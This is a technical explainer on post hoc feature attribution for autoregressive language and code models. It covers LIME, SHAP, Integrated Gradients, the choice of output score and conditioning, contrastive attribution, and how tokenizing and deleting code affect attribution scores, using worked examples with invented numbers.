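# Post hoc feature attribution for autoregressive language and code models

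## What an attribution score is, and how a language model writes text and code

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, called its attribution score, for how much that part contributed to the output. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that users want to know which features mattered and by how much. A positive score means that a part pushed the output up, and a negative score means that it pushed the output down.

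Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to sort a list in descending order, and the assistant writes a function that sorts it in ascending order. Attribution scores might show that the phrase "in descending order" had almost no effect on the faulty line, in which case the programmer would reword the request. Or they might show that the phrase had a strong effect but a code sample elsewhere in the prompt had a stronger one in the opposite direction, and the programmer would remove the sample instead.

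Such scores are "post hoc" because an analyst computes them after training, on the model as it stands. They are also "local", meaning that each score applies to one input and one output, so a word that matters a great deal in one prompt may not matter at all in another.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are often smaller than words. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies are large, with about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5. In an example from Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens because the tokenizer splits "Krusty" into " Kr" and "usty" and "Krab" into " Kr" and "ab". Tokenizers split code in the same way, and *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (2025) gives the example of the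 function name `getUserDetails`, which may become `get`, `User` and `Details`.

The model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then transforms these lists. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes this sequence from tokens to embeddings, logits and probabilities.

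In an invented example, a model completes the Python prompt `def add(a, b): return` using a vocabulary of only three tokens, ` a`, ` b` and ` sum`. Their logits are 5, 3 and 2. The exponentials of these logits are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 175.9. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The software that runs the model now picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose it picks ` a`. The software adds that token to the end of the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call a model that works in this left-to-right loop autoregressive. Suppose the next two picks, now from a full vocabulary, are ` +` with probability 0.90 and ` b` with probability 0.95. The function now ends in `return a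 + b`.

The probability of the whole completion is the product of the three steps: 0.84 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.72. For a prompt x and an output of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the general formula is

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

where the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it involves no approximation.

These products shrink quickly as tokens are added. A function of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion. Analysts therefore usually work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The three steps above have log-probabilities of −0.17, −0.11 and −0.05, which add up to −0.33 for the completion. A log-probability is never above zero, values nearer zero mean higher probabilities, and adding 1 to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e. In the Krusty Krab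 example, the model gave the answer "No" a log-probability of about −1.02, or a probability of 36%.

In the formula, the probability of every token after the first depends on both the prompt and the tokens the model has already produced, called the generated prefix. For example, the model had already output ` a` when it computed the probability of ` +`, so ` a` was part of its input. The formula also works for text that the model did not choose. An analyst can place a fixed line of code after any prompt and read off the log-probability that the model assigns to it, then change the prompt and measure how that log-probability changes. This requires access to the probabilities, and Mindful Modeler points out that some commercial models return only the top few, or none.

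### What attribution is, and what it is not

In formal terms, an attribution method takes a model f and an input x with d features, and returns d numbers. The output f(x) has to be a single number, such as a logit or a log-probability. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a definition that covers many of the methods in use. They treat the explanation as a small model in its own right:

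g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Each z is 1 if a part of the input is present and 0 if it is absent. Each φ is the score of that part, and φ₀ is the value with every part absent. With every part present, φ₀ and the scores should add up to the real model's output, or close to it. Lundberg and Lee call methods of this form additive. A sum is appealing because it is easy to read, but it has no term for an effect that two parts of the input have together and neither has alone.

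Four other things are mistaken for feature attribution or share its name. Attention weights are numbers inside a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, that set how much one position draws on another. They cover only one of the routes by which a token can influence the output, and they have no sign to distinguish support from opposition. A model's stated reasons are more text generated by the same next-token loop, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the earlier answer. Circuit analysis assigns credit to components inside the network, such as neurons and attention heads. It addresses how the model processed an input, while attribution, according to Bau Lab's *Week 7*, concerns what the model used. Training-data attribution traces an output to training examples, which may have nothing to do with the wording of the prompt.

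Methods for scoring inputs, training data and model components differ more in purpose than in technique. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the three kinds and found the same techniques in all of them: perturbing something and watching the output, taking gradients (rates of change), and fitting a linear approximation. An attribution score for a prompt still describes only the prompt.

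### Four families, first built for one output

The oldest of the four families fits a simple model around one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which hides random subsets of the words in a text, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results. In one demonstration, LIME exposed a flaw in the data that the classifier's accuracy did not reveal. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, LIME picked out words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

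Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the input features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Lundberg and Lee list three earlier methods that also applied Shapley values to predictions. Their contribution was to show that LIME and several other methods share the additive form above, and that only Shapley values meet a certain set of conditions within it.

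*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. The method starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information", and moves in a straight line to the real input, adding up the gradient along the way. It therefore needs access to the inside of the network, whereas LIME needs only the network's outputs.

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced contextual decomposition in *Beyond Word Importance*. They built it for the LSTM, a type of network that processes text one word at a time and was standard before the transformer. The method scores a whole phrase by splitting the network's internal values into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves anything else. In "used to be my favorite", a negative phrase from a review, it gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly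 negative one. The word-by-word methods they compared it with rated "favorite" as neutral or negative.

All four families began with models that have one output to explain. LIME explains a classifier one class at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for a function that returns a single number between 0 and 1, and Murdoch and colleagues tested their method on networks that label a review positive or negative. A text generator has no single output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that explaining "the output" of a generator can mean answering several distinct questions, because each generated token is both a result and an input.

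A language model that predicts one token is a classifier with a very large number of classes, as Mindful Modeler observes, so any of the four approaches can in principle score that one prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in their original paper with an English-to-German translation system, attributing the probability of each output token to the tokens of the English sentence. Most of the attribution for "und" went to "and", and most of the attribution for "morgen" went to "morning".

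The first difficulty is the number of scores. An eight-token input and a six-token answer give 48 scores, one for each pair of input and answer tokens, and a request for a real program gives many thousands. Research on code was slow to address this difficulty. In *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models for Code*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) reviewed 146 studies and called for more work on explaining code generation, because explanation research had concentrated on classification tasks such as predicting defects.

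### A small example with invented numbers

The methods are easiest to compare on a case where the model's behaviour is fully known. Take a coding model that receives the function header `def arrange(items):` and an instruction in three units:

- A: "sort the list"
- B: "in descending order"
- C: "return a copy"

The model writes the line `return sorted(items, reverse=True)`. The target score, the number to be explained, is the log-probability of that whole line. The header always stays in place and receives no score. An analyst can remove any of the three units, keep the line fixed, and measure its log-probability again. With three units there are eight possible combinations. Sarpong and Commey use the standard name value function for a rule v(S) that gives the model's score when only the units in the set S are present. Here it is in full, with invented values:

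| Units present | v(S), log-probability of the line | Probability of the line |
|---|---|---|
| none | −12 | 0.000006 |
| A | −6 | 0.0025 |
| B | −10 | 0.00005 |
| C | −11 | 0.00002 |
| A and B | −2 | 0.14 |
| A and C | −5 | 0.007 |
| B and C | −9 | 0.0001 |
| A, B and C | −1 | 0.37 |

The full instruction raises the score from −12 to −1, so there are 11 points to share out among the three units.

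Unit C's share is easy to assign because C adds one point wherever it appears, raising the score from −12 to −11 on its own, from −6 to −5 next to A, and from −2 to −1 next to A and B. Unit B's effect depends on A. B raises the score by two points on its own, from −12 to −10, but by four when A is already there, from −6 to −2. This difference is plausible because "in descending order" has little to modify without "sort".

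The extra effect is the interaction between A and B, the part that appears only when both are present. To isolate it, take the score with both units, subtract the score with each one alone, and add back the score with neither: −2 + 6 + 10 − 12 = 2. The same sum for A and C gives −5 + 6 + 11 − 12 = 0, and for B and C it also gives zero. Nothing further appears when all three units are together. One formula therefore reproduces the whole table, with each letter equal to 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is absent:

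v = −12 + 6A + 2B + C + 2AB

Of the 11 points, six come from A alone, two from B alone and one from C alone. The other two come from the term 2AB, and attribution methods differ in how they assign them. A method might split them evenly, assign them all to one unit, or report them as a separate score for the pair. A cruder approach, removing one unit at a time from the full instruction, counts them twice, once for A and once for B.

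More measurements of this model would not settle how to divide the two points between A and B. The table already shows everything about how the line's score responds to the three units, and the two points belong to A and B jointly, so any division is a convention. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They showed that the scores from fourteen methods, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, are all weighted sums of the effects that inputs have individually and in groups. The methods differ mainly in the weights. In their example, a detector for study rooms gives three points for a book and two more if a desk, a lamp and a book all appear. Shapley values give the book 3⅔ points, its own three plus a third of the shared two, while removing one input at a time gives it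 five.

A real prompt with twenty units would need a table of more than a million rows, so methods have to sample or take shortcuts. Their scores then differ because of approximation errors as well as conventions. Real prompts also have many more interactions. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) broke language models' scores on masked inputs into effects of this kind and usually found between 50 and 150 that mattered for a single input. Some came from words that work only in combination, as "sort" and "descending" do here. Others came from words that can stand in for one another, so removing one changes little as long as the other remains.

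## Deciding which output score and which tokens to explain

The sorting example involved several unexplained choices. A programmer would need a different setup to find out why the model wrote `reverse`, because by that point the model's input included both the instruction and the tokens it had already written, `return sorted(items,`.

A generator's list of inputs grows as it writes, as *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software toolkit of the same name, points out. Classifiers do not have this problem, because a label never goes back into the classifier. The 48 scores for the eight-token question and six-token answer covered only the question's tokens. Counting the answer's earlier tokens as inputs adds another 15 scores: none for the first answer token, one for the second, and so on up to five for the sixth.

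An analyst can explain the score for one generated token or for the whole generated text, and can attribute that score to the prompt alone or to both the prompt and the tokens the model has already generated.

### The five choices of the Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that a set of scores means little until the analyst states five choices, and calls that statement an Attribution Contract. The initials of the five spell SCOPE:

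- **Score:** the number to explain, such as a logit, a probability or a log-probability. The sorting example used a log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** what the analyst holds fixed. A fixed token stays in the model's input at its real value, but the analyst never removes or alters it and it gets no score. The function header had this role in the sorting example, and so did the generated line.
- **Output:** the token, span or text whose origin is in question, here the line `return sorted(items, reverse=True)`.
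- **Process:** how the model generates. A diffusion language model does not write from left to right but refines a whole sequence over many passes, so an analyst can also ask which pass settled on "Paris" as the capital of France.
- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that may receive credit, in this case units A, B and C.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for attributing long reasoning responses, states fully what it explains. It stores a model's response and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. It then replaces chosen prompt tokens with an end-of-text marker, keeps everything else the same, and adds up the log-probabilities of the same response again. It divides the difference between the two totals among the replaced tokens, and all other tokens get exactly zero.

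Nguyen does not say which contract is best, since that depends on what the analyst wants to know.

### Three questions about one word

In Nguyen's example, a model receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and writes "Le chien est noir." Suppose the word to explain is "noir".

A local next-token explanation identifies which earlier tokens, in either the prompt or the generated prefix "Le chien est", helped the model predict "noir". The score to explain is log p(noir | prompt, Le chien est). Integrated Gradients assigns most of the attribution to the prefix, which is sensible because "Le chien est" greatly narrows down the next word.

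For the prompt-conditioned question, we use the same score but hold "Le chien est" fixed and assign credit only to the prompt tokens. Most of the credit now goes to "black".

The whole-span question is about the full sentence instead of a single word. Its score is log p(Le chien est noir | prompt), and again only the prompt can receive credit. "Dog" can now receive credit for "chien" as well. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of score for more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions.

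Code makes the differences larger because programs repeat names. Take an invented prompt that contains the header `def add_up(prices):` and two sentences, "Add up the prices. Call the result total." The model writes:

```
total = sum(prices)
return total
```

Suppose the last `total` has a probability of 0.98. Changing the name in the first line from `total` to `s` lowers that probability to 0.02, a drop of 3.9 in log-probability. Deleting "Call the result total" from the prompt instead, with the original code unchanged, lowers it only to 0.97, a drop of 0.01 in log-probability. Under the local question, the earlier variable therefore gets nearly all the credit and the naming instruction gets almost none.

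The prompt-conditioned question does not rescue the instruction. It removes the earlier `total` from the competition, but the instruction's own effect on the last token is still 0.01. The instruction did its work one line earlier. Deleting it cuts the probability of the first `total` from 0.90 to 0.30, a drop of 1.1. The whole-span question counts both occurrences, so it gives the instruction about 1.1 points if the other tokens do not change. (Another remedy is to pass the credit on a generated token back to the prompt, the approach of *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025).)

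A whole-span score can hide opposite effects because they cancel. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a sentence about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and scored how parts of the sentence affected his supposed hobbies. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to about −0.07, so a reader who saw only the total would conclude that the city hardly mattered.

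### How much credit goes to the model's own words

Nguyen measured the size of the problem on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each answer token, scoring every earlier token, and summed the absolute values of the scores.

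| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| User's question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Template tokens are the markers that a chat system puts around each message. Much of their share of the attribution went to the marker that opens the input, which tends to absorb attribution despite having no content. The model's own words received more attribution than the question, even though the answers were very short.

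Nguyen then held the generated prefix fixed and computed the scores again, which changed the order of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the old one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens were the same. The order changed because Integrated Gradients computes scores along a path from the baseline to the real input. With the prefix fixed, the model receives the complete prefix at every point on that path, so the prompt tokens get their scores in a different context. An analyst who wants prompt-conditioned scores therefore has to compute them afresh and cannot get them by hiding part of a local map.

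These figures come from one method, one model and one kind of task. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the score change, but on this model they don't because of how it routes tokens. We can't infer from the 29% what happens in a 200-token function. The prefix's share could plausibly be larger there, since a longer output puts more generated text before each new token.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading local scores as if they were about the prompt. Typically, a summary contains an invented fact, and a developer runs an attribution method on the invented word, scoring both the source document and the summary so far. Most of the credit goes to the summary words just before the invented one, and little goes to the document. These scores only show which tokens helped predict the next one, but the developer wrongly concludes that the document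 had nothing to do with the error and starts adjusting how the model picks its tokens. To find out whether a passage in the document contributed to the error, the developer has to hold the summary so far fixed and assign credit only to the document.

That advice needs a qualification, for the same reason as in the `total` example. If the summary went wrong two sentences earlier and the invented word follows from that mistake, holding those sentences fixed hides how the document contributed to the error. In that case, the developer should explain the earlier sentences too.

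Attributing an output to the prefix can also be correct. Sarti and colleagues looked at a translation system that turned "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with *zijn* ("his") in place of "her". The scores gave some weight to the system's earlier choice of *leraar*, a male teacher. When the researchers replaced that word with the gender-neutral *leerkracht*, the probability of *haar* ("her") rose by 20 percentage points, so the system's earlier word was part of the cause.

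### Logit, log-probability or probability

It might seem not to matter which of the three scores the analyst picks for a single token. When a token's probability rises, so does its log-probability, and both put the candidates for the next token in the same order as their logits. Yet when Nguyen changed only the score and kept the model, prompts, target tokens and method the same, the rankings of the prompt tokens changed considerably:

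| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The gradients explain why. Write z_k for the logit of token k and p_k for its probability. The log-probability is the logit minus a term that depends on every logit in the vocabulary:

log p_k = z_k − log(Σ_j e^(z_j))

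The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. Taking gradients gives:

∇ log p_k = ∇z_k − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

∇p_k = p_k × ∇ log p_k

The sum in the first gradient is the average change in the candidate tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities. The log-probability gradient subtracts this average from the change in the explained token's logit, while the logit gradient leaves it out. In the three-token example, ` a` had a probability of 0.84. Suppose one input feature raises all three logits at a rate of 2, and another raises only the logit of ` a`, at a rate of 1. The first feature scores higher on the logit, with 2 against 1. On the log-probability, it scores 2 − 2 = 0, because raising every logit equally changes no probability, and the second feature scores 1 − 0.84 = 0.16.

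The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by p_k. At any one input, this factor is the same for every feature, so both gradients rank the features in the same order. But p_k varies along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so using probability instead of log-probability gives little weight to points where the token is very unlikely.

Methods that remove units are also sensitive to the choice of score. In the sorting example, removing A, B or C from the full instruction lowers the log-probability by 8, 4 or 1 points, respectively, and the probability by 0.37, 0.36 or 0.23. Both sets of numbers are correct, but C has only an eighth of A's effect on log-probability and more than half of its effect on probability, where A and B are almost tied.

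An analyst may also want to explain something other than the probability of one token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers three options for a single position: the logit of one token, the shape of the whole distribution, or the model's confidence. The paper applies the second to a translation of Dante, where a line could be worded in many ways, so choosing any single word to explain would be somewhat arbitrary. Scores for the whole distribution picked out the Italian phrase behind all the candidates.

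### Why this token rather than that one

A token's probability depends on how well it fits the grammar, the topic and the tone, among other things, and a single set of scores mixes the evidence for all of them. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed comparing the token the model chose, the target, with a specific alternative, the foil. In their example, GPT-2 continued the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores tend to favour the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains the "-ing" but little else. Contrastive scores highlight "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

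The change to the method is small. The analyst explains the difference between two logits instead of one logit. This also removes one of the choices above, because the vocabulary-wide term is the same for both tokens and cancels:

log p_target − log p_foil = z_target − z_foil

Consider an invented coding case. The prompt contains the instruction "keep prices of at least 100" and a sample comment, `# example: p > 50`. The model writes `return [p for p in prices if p` and then ` >`, where the instruction calls for ` >=`. Removing one part of the input at a time gives these logits:

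| Part removed | Logit of ` >` | Logit of ` >=` | Score for ` >` alone | Score for ` >` over ` >=` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7 | 6 | | |
| `if` in the generated prefix | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| sample comment | 4 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| "at least" | 7.5 | 4 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The first score is how far the logit of ` >` falls when the part is removed. The contrastive score is how far the gap between the two logits falls. For "at least", the gap is 1 with the full input and 3.5 without the phrase, so the score is 1 − 3.5 = −2.5. Ordinary attribution ranks `if` highest, since the model needs it to predict any comparison, and makes "at least" look unimportant. The contrastive scores show that the model did respond to "at least", but that the sample comment had an equally large effect in the opposite direction, so the programmer should change the comment.

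Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which one word determines which continuation is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Contrastive scores helped people less. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and were right 61% of the time with no explanation, 63% to 64% with ordinary scores and 65% to 66% with contrastive ones. When GPT-2 was wrong, they were right 52% of the time with contrastive scores, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

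A contrast also needs a good foil, or alternative token, and in real code there is often none. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 failures of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the coding benchmark EvalPlus. For each failure, they looked for the earliest token at which the program went wrong, then for a likely alternative that would lead to a correct program. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. Only 19.6% of the failures, about 53 programs, met these criteria. The rate was similar for following instructions (20.8%) and long agent tasks (17.0%), and higher for mathematics (40.7%). The criteria were strict and the model was weak, so a stronger model might recover from a corrected token more often. Still, many programs fail because they follow a wrong plan, which can't be traced to a single token.

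According to the Inseq documentation, a tokenizer may split "helpless" and "helpful" into different numbers of pieces, which makes a token-by-token comparison awkward. Operators can have the same problem. If a tokenizer splits `>=` into `>` and `=`, then `>` and `>=` begin with the same token, and the choice between them comes one position later.

### Matching the choices to the question

For an autoregressive model the process is always the same, which leaves the other choices to settle:

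| Developer's question | Score | Held fixed | Eligible for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model write this token here? | log-probability of the token | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| Which part of my prompt led to this token, given the code before it? | log-probability of the token | generated prefix | prompt |
| Which part of my prompt led to this function? | summed log-probability of the function | the function | prompt |
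| Why `>` rather than `>=`? | difference between the two logits | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| Why was the model unsure at this point? | entropy (how evenly the probability is spread) | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |

A developer who asks what the model would write for a different prompt needs new output, and Nguyen treats that as a separate contract.

Users who don't choose an output score and a set of tokens get their software's defaults, which differ between Inseq and Captum, two widely used open-source toolkits. By default, Inseq explains the probability of the next token. For GPT-style models it scores all the preceding text, including the generated prefix, so its output corresponds to the top row of the table, with probability in place of log-probability. When the method uses gradients, Inseq also drops the signs and rescales the scores so that they add up to one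 for each generated token. The displayed scores therefore can't show that a phrase made a token less likely, and any credit given to the prefix reduces the prompt's share. Inseq's tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* says that converting logits to probabilities "doesn't affect the attribution scores", but Nguyen's correlations contradict this.

Captum explains log-probabilities. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, it returns scores for the whole output and, with most methods, for each output token too. In the source code, Captum appends the earlier output tokens unchanged and discards any scores assigned to them, so only the prompt receives credit. With Integrated Gradients, it also keeps those tokens at their real values along the whole path. Its defaults therefore answer the questions in the second and third rows. Nguyen describes both toolkits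 as typically explaining the next token's log-probability with the prefix eligible, but neither toolkit's code fully matches that description. Two developers could run Integrated Gradients on the same model and program, one with each toolkit, and get different rankings without either making an error.

If the user doesn't supply an output to explain, Captum has the model generate up to 25 tokens, choosing the most likely token at each step. That is only a line or two of code, so a developer who wants scores for a whole function has to supply that function as the output.

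## Dividing a prompt or program into units and removing them

Once an analyst has settled which score to explain and which part of the input may receive credit, two choices remain before a removal-based method such as LIME can run. The analyst has to divide the input into units, such as tokens, lines or sentences, and has to decide how to make a unit absent. (Integrated Gradients needs a similar decision about its baseline, which a later section covers.) Code makes both choices harder than prose does. Take this invented Python function, which a developer has pasted into a prompt:

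```
def mean_price(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price
    return total / len(items)
```

### How tokenizers cut up code

Python divides this text according to its grammar. The name `mean_price` is one element, each bracket is another, and an extra space between two elements changes nothing. A language model's tokenizer merges characters that often appear side by side in the text it was built from. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives examples from Java and Python. The tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, keeps `(String` as one token, and combines the two brackets, the colon and the line break after `main` into one token. The first line of the function above might become `def`, ` mean`, `_price`, `(items` and a last token made of `):` and the line break.

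In code, token-level attribution can split the score for one name across several tokens. It can also give a bracket and a parameter a single combined score when they share a token, as in `(items`. Some elements have no token of their own, so an analyst can't test the dot in `.factorial` by removing it alone.

Tokenizers can also split indentation. According to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), common tokenizers separate the last space from a run of spaces so that more words start with a space. The eight spaces before `total += item.price` would then become a token of seven spaces followed by ` total`, and removing the whitespace token would leave one space of indentation.

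*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) proposes ways to measure the mismatch between tokens and units of code. One counts how many of the smallest elements in the abstract syntax tree, the tree of statements and expressions that a parser builds from source code, begin and end exactly where tokens do. Another counts how many programmer-chosen names take more than one token. Meister trained language models that differed only in their tokenizers. Across 19 of them, split names correlated weakly (−0.21) with scores on a benchmark of short Python tasks, so splitting names may do little harm to code generation.

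Tokenization can change what a model writes. Li and colleagues rewrote programs without changing their behaviour, for example by adding a space after a dot, and gave both versions to nine models. The output of the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, switched between correct and incorrect in 6.09% of the affected cases, and in up to 60% under a single rewriting rule. Deleting a unit from a program can also change how the tokenizer splits the surrounding text, so part of the resulting score may reflect that change rather than the unit's content.

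### Grouping tokens, and when their scores add up

The usual remedy is to score larger units. These can be lines of a program, nodes of its syntax tree (such as a whole loop), or individual requirements in a written request, like units A, B and C in the sorting example. Captum accepts a "feature mask" specifying which tokens to remove together, and Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping closely related features, such as a city and its state. FeatureSHAP, a method for whole programs described in a later section, has a component that splits the input into units.

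Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, measured how grouping tokens changes attribution scores on code. To explain each token written by a small Python model, they built up a set of earlier tokens, each time adding the one that most raised the probability of the model's prediction. The median influence of a single token was below 0.012. After they sorted tokens into categories such as loops, operators and identifiers, the medians were mostly around 0.06 to 0.07. The entropy of the scores, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 18–21 bits to about 10.

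The fall in entropy is, on its own, weak evidence for Khati and colleagues' claim that their categories capture real structure in the model's reasoning, because merging outcomes can never raise entropy and a random grouping would lower it too. Their categories also pool tokens from many programs. This helps answer questions such as whether a model relies on indentation, but it doesn't show a developer which loop or line mattered in one faulty program.

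Adding up token scores instead of scoring a group directly can give the wrong result when parts of the group interact. In the sorting example, removing A alone from the full instruction lowers the log-probability by 8 and removing B alone lowers it by 4, for a total of 12. Removing both leaves only C and lowers the log-probability from −1 to −11, a drop of 10. The sum is too high by 2, the size of the interaction between A and B. B and C do not interact, so the separate drops of 4 and 1 add up to the drop of 5 from removing both.

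The pieces of a name usually interact. Suppose the model continues the prompt with a call to `mean_price`, and removing either ` mean` or `_price` from the definition lowers the call's score by 5 points, because either removal leaves the name incomplete. Removing both lowers it by 6. Adding the two separate effects would give this name an importance of 10, while an equally useful name that was a single token would get 6.

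Methods with completeness, such as Shapley values, avoid this kind of double counting because their scores add up to the total change. But adding up a group's scores can give a different answer from treating the group as one unit. Suppose 6 points appear only when ` mean`, `_price` and a third token are all present. If the tokens are scored separately, each gets 2 points, so the two that form the name get 4 in total. If the name is scored as one unit, there are two contributors and each gets 3. Both answers are valid, so the analyst has to choose the units before computing the scores and report that choice.

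Summing token scores is also a problem when the software has dropped their signs, as Inseq does by default for gradient methods. Positive and negative scores then can't cancel, and a long line gets a large total just because it has many tokens.

### What deletion does to a program

The simplest way to make a unit absent is to delete it. In prose this often leaves awkward grammar: *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great". In code, deleting one small unit can make the whole program invalid. Here is what happens to the five-line function:

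| Deleted | Result |
|---|---|
| line 1, the definition | does not parse: the code begins with an unexpected indent |
| the final `)` | does not parse: a bracket never closes |
| the indent of line 4 | does not parse: the loop has no body |
| line 2, `total = 0` | parses, but fails when run because `total` has no starting value |
| lines 3 and 4, the whole loop | parses and runs, but returns 0 |

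Suppose again that the model goes on to write a call to `mean_price`. Deleting line 1 removes the name needed for the call and also leaves four indented lines without a function header. The drop in the call's log-probability combines both effects, and the analyst can't tell from that number how much each contributes.

The final bracket is a clearer example. The text before it on the line makes a `)` almost certain to come next, so deleting it removes hardly any information. If the call's log-probability still falls by half a point, nearly all of the drop is due to the broken code. A map of deletion scores would still show the bracket as an influential part of the prompt.

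Deleting whole nodes of the syntax tree helps, as the last row shows. If deleting a node would break the surrounding code, an analyst can replace it with something harmless. In Python, the statement `pass` does nothing and can replace the body of a loop or function. Neither approach helps with a missing definition, because code that calls an undefined function is unusual even if it is syntactically valid.

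### Other ways to make a unit absent

The alternatives to deletion all put something in the gap. For the instruction "sort the list in descending order", with "descending" as the unit to remove, the options look like this:

| Operation | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "sort the list in order" | can break grammar or syntax, and moves later tokens |
| Padding | a padding token or a list of zeros in the gap | unfamiliar input |
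| Placeholder | "sort the list in some order" | the wording is the analyst's own and carries a meaning |
| Plausible replacement | "sort the list in ascending order" | can introduce a rival instruction |
| Averaging | each possible word in turn, weighted by its probability | very expensive |

Padding is not a neutral replacement for a removed unit, because most autoregressive models have not been trained to treat any token as "absent". They learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, which has no gaps, so their response to a gap is a side effect of that training. DeltaTrace uses the end-of-text marker as a filler, but models learn that this marker means a document has ended.

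Some models learn to handle missing tokens during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents one such model, a diffusion language model called Steerling-8B. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the model has to restore them. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", and an analyst can use it to remove any token without producing unfamiliar input.

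An existing autoregressive model can acquire something similar through further training. Before computing their scores, Khati and colleagues trained their Python model for 60,000 more steps on inputs with tokens dropped at random. Zhao and Shan (2024) object in *ReAGent* that the explanation may then describe the retrained model and not the original. Retraining is also costly for a large model, and impossible for a developer who can access the model only through a company's interface.

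How tokens are removed can affect conclusions about attribution methods. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared four ways of removing the tokens that an attribution method marked as important: rewriting them with a separate editor model, replacing them with neutral tokens, erasing them, and blocking the model's attention to them. With a Gemma chat model, every approach except the editor often produced inputs that a statistical test flagged as unlike normal text. The faithfulness ranking of the attribution methods also changed with the type of removal.

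### Replacing tokens with plausible ones

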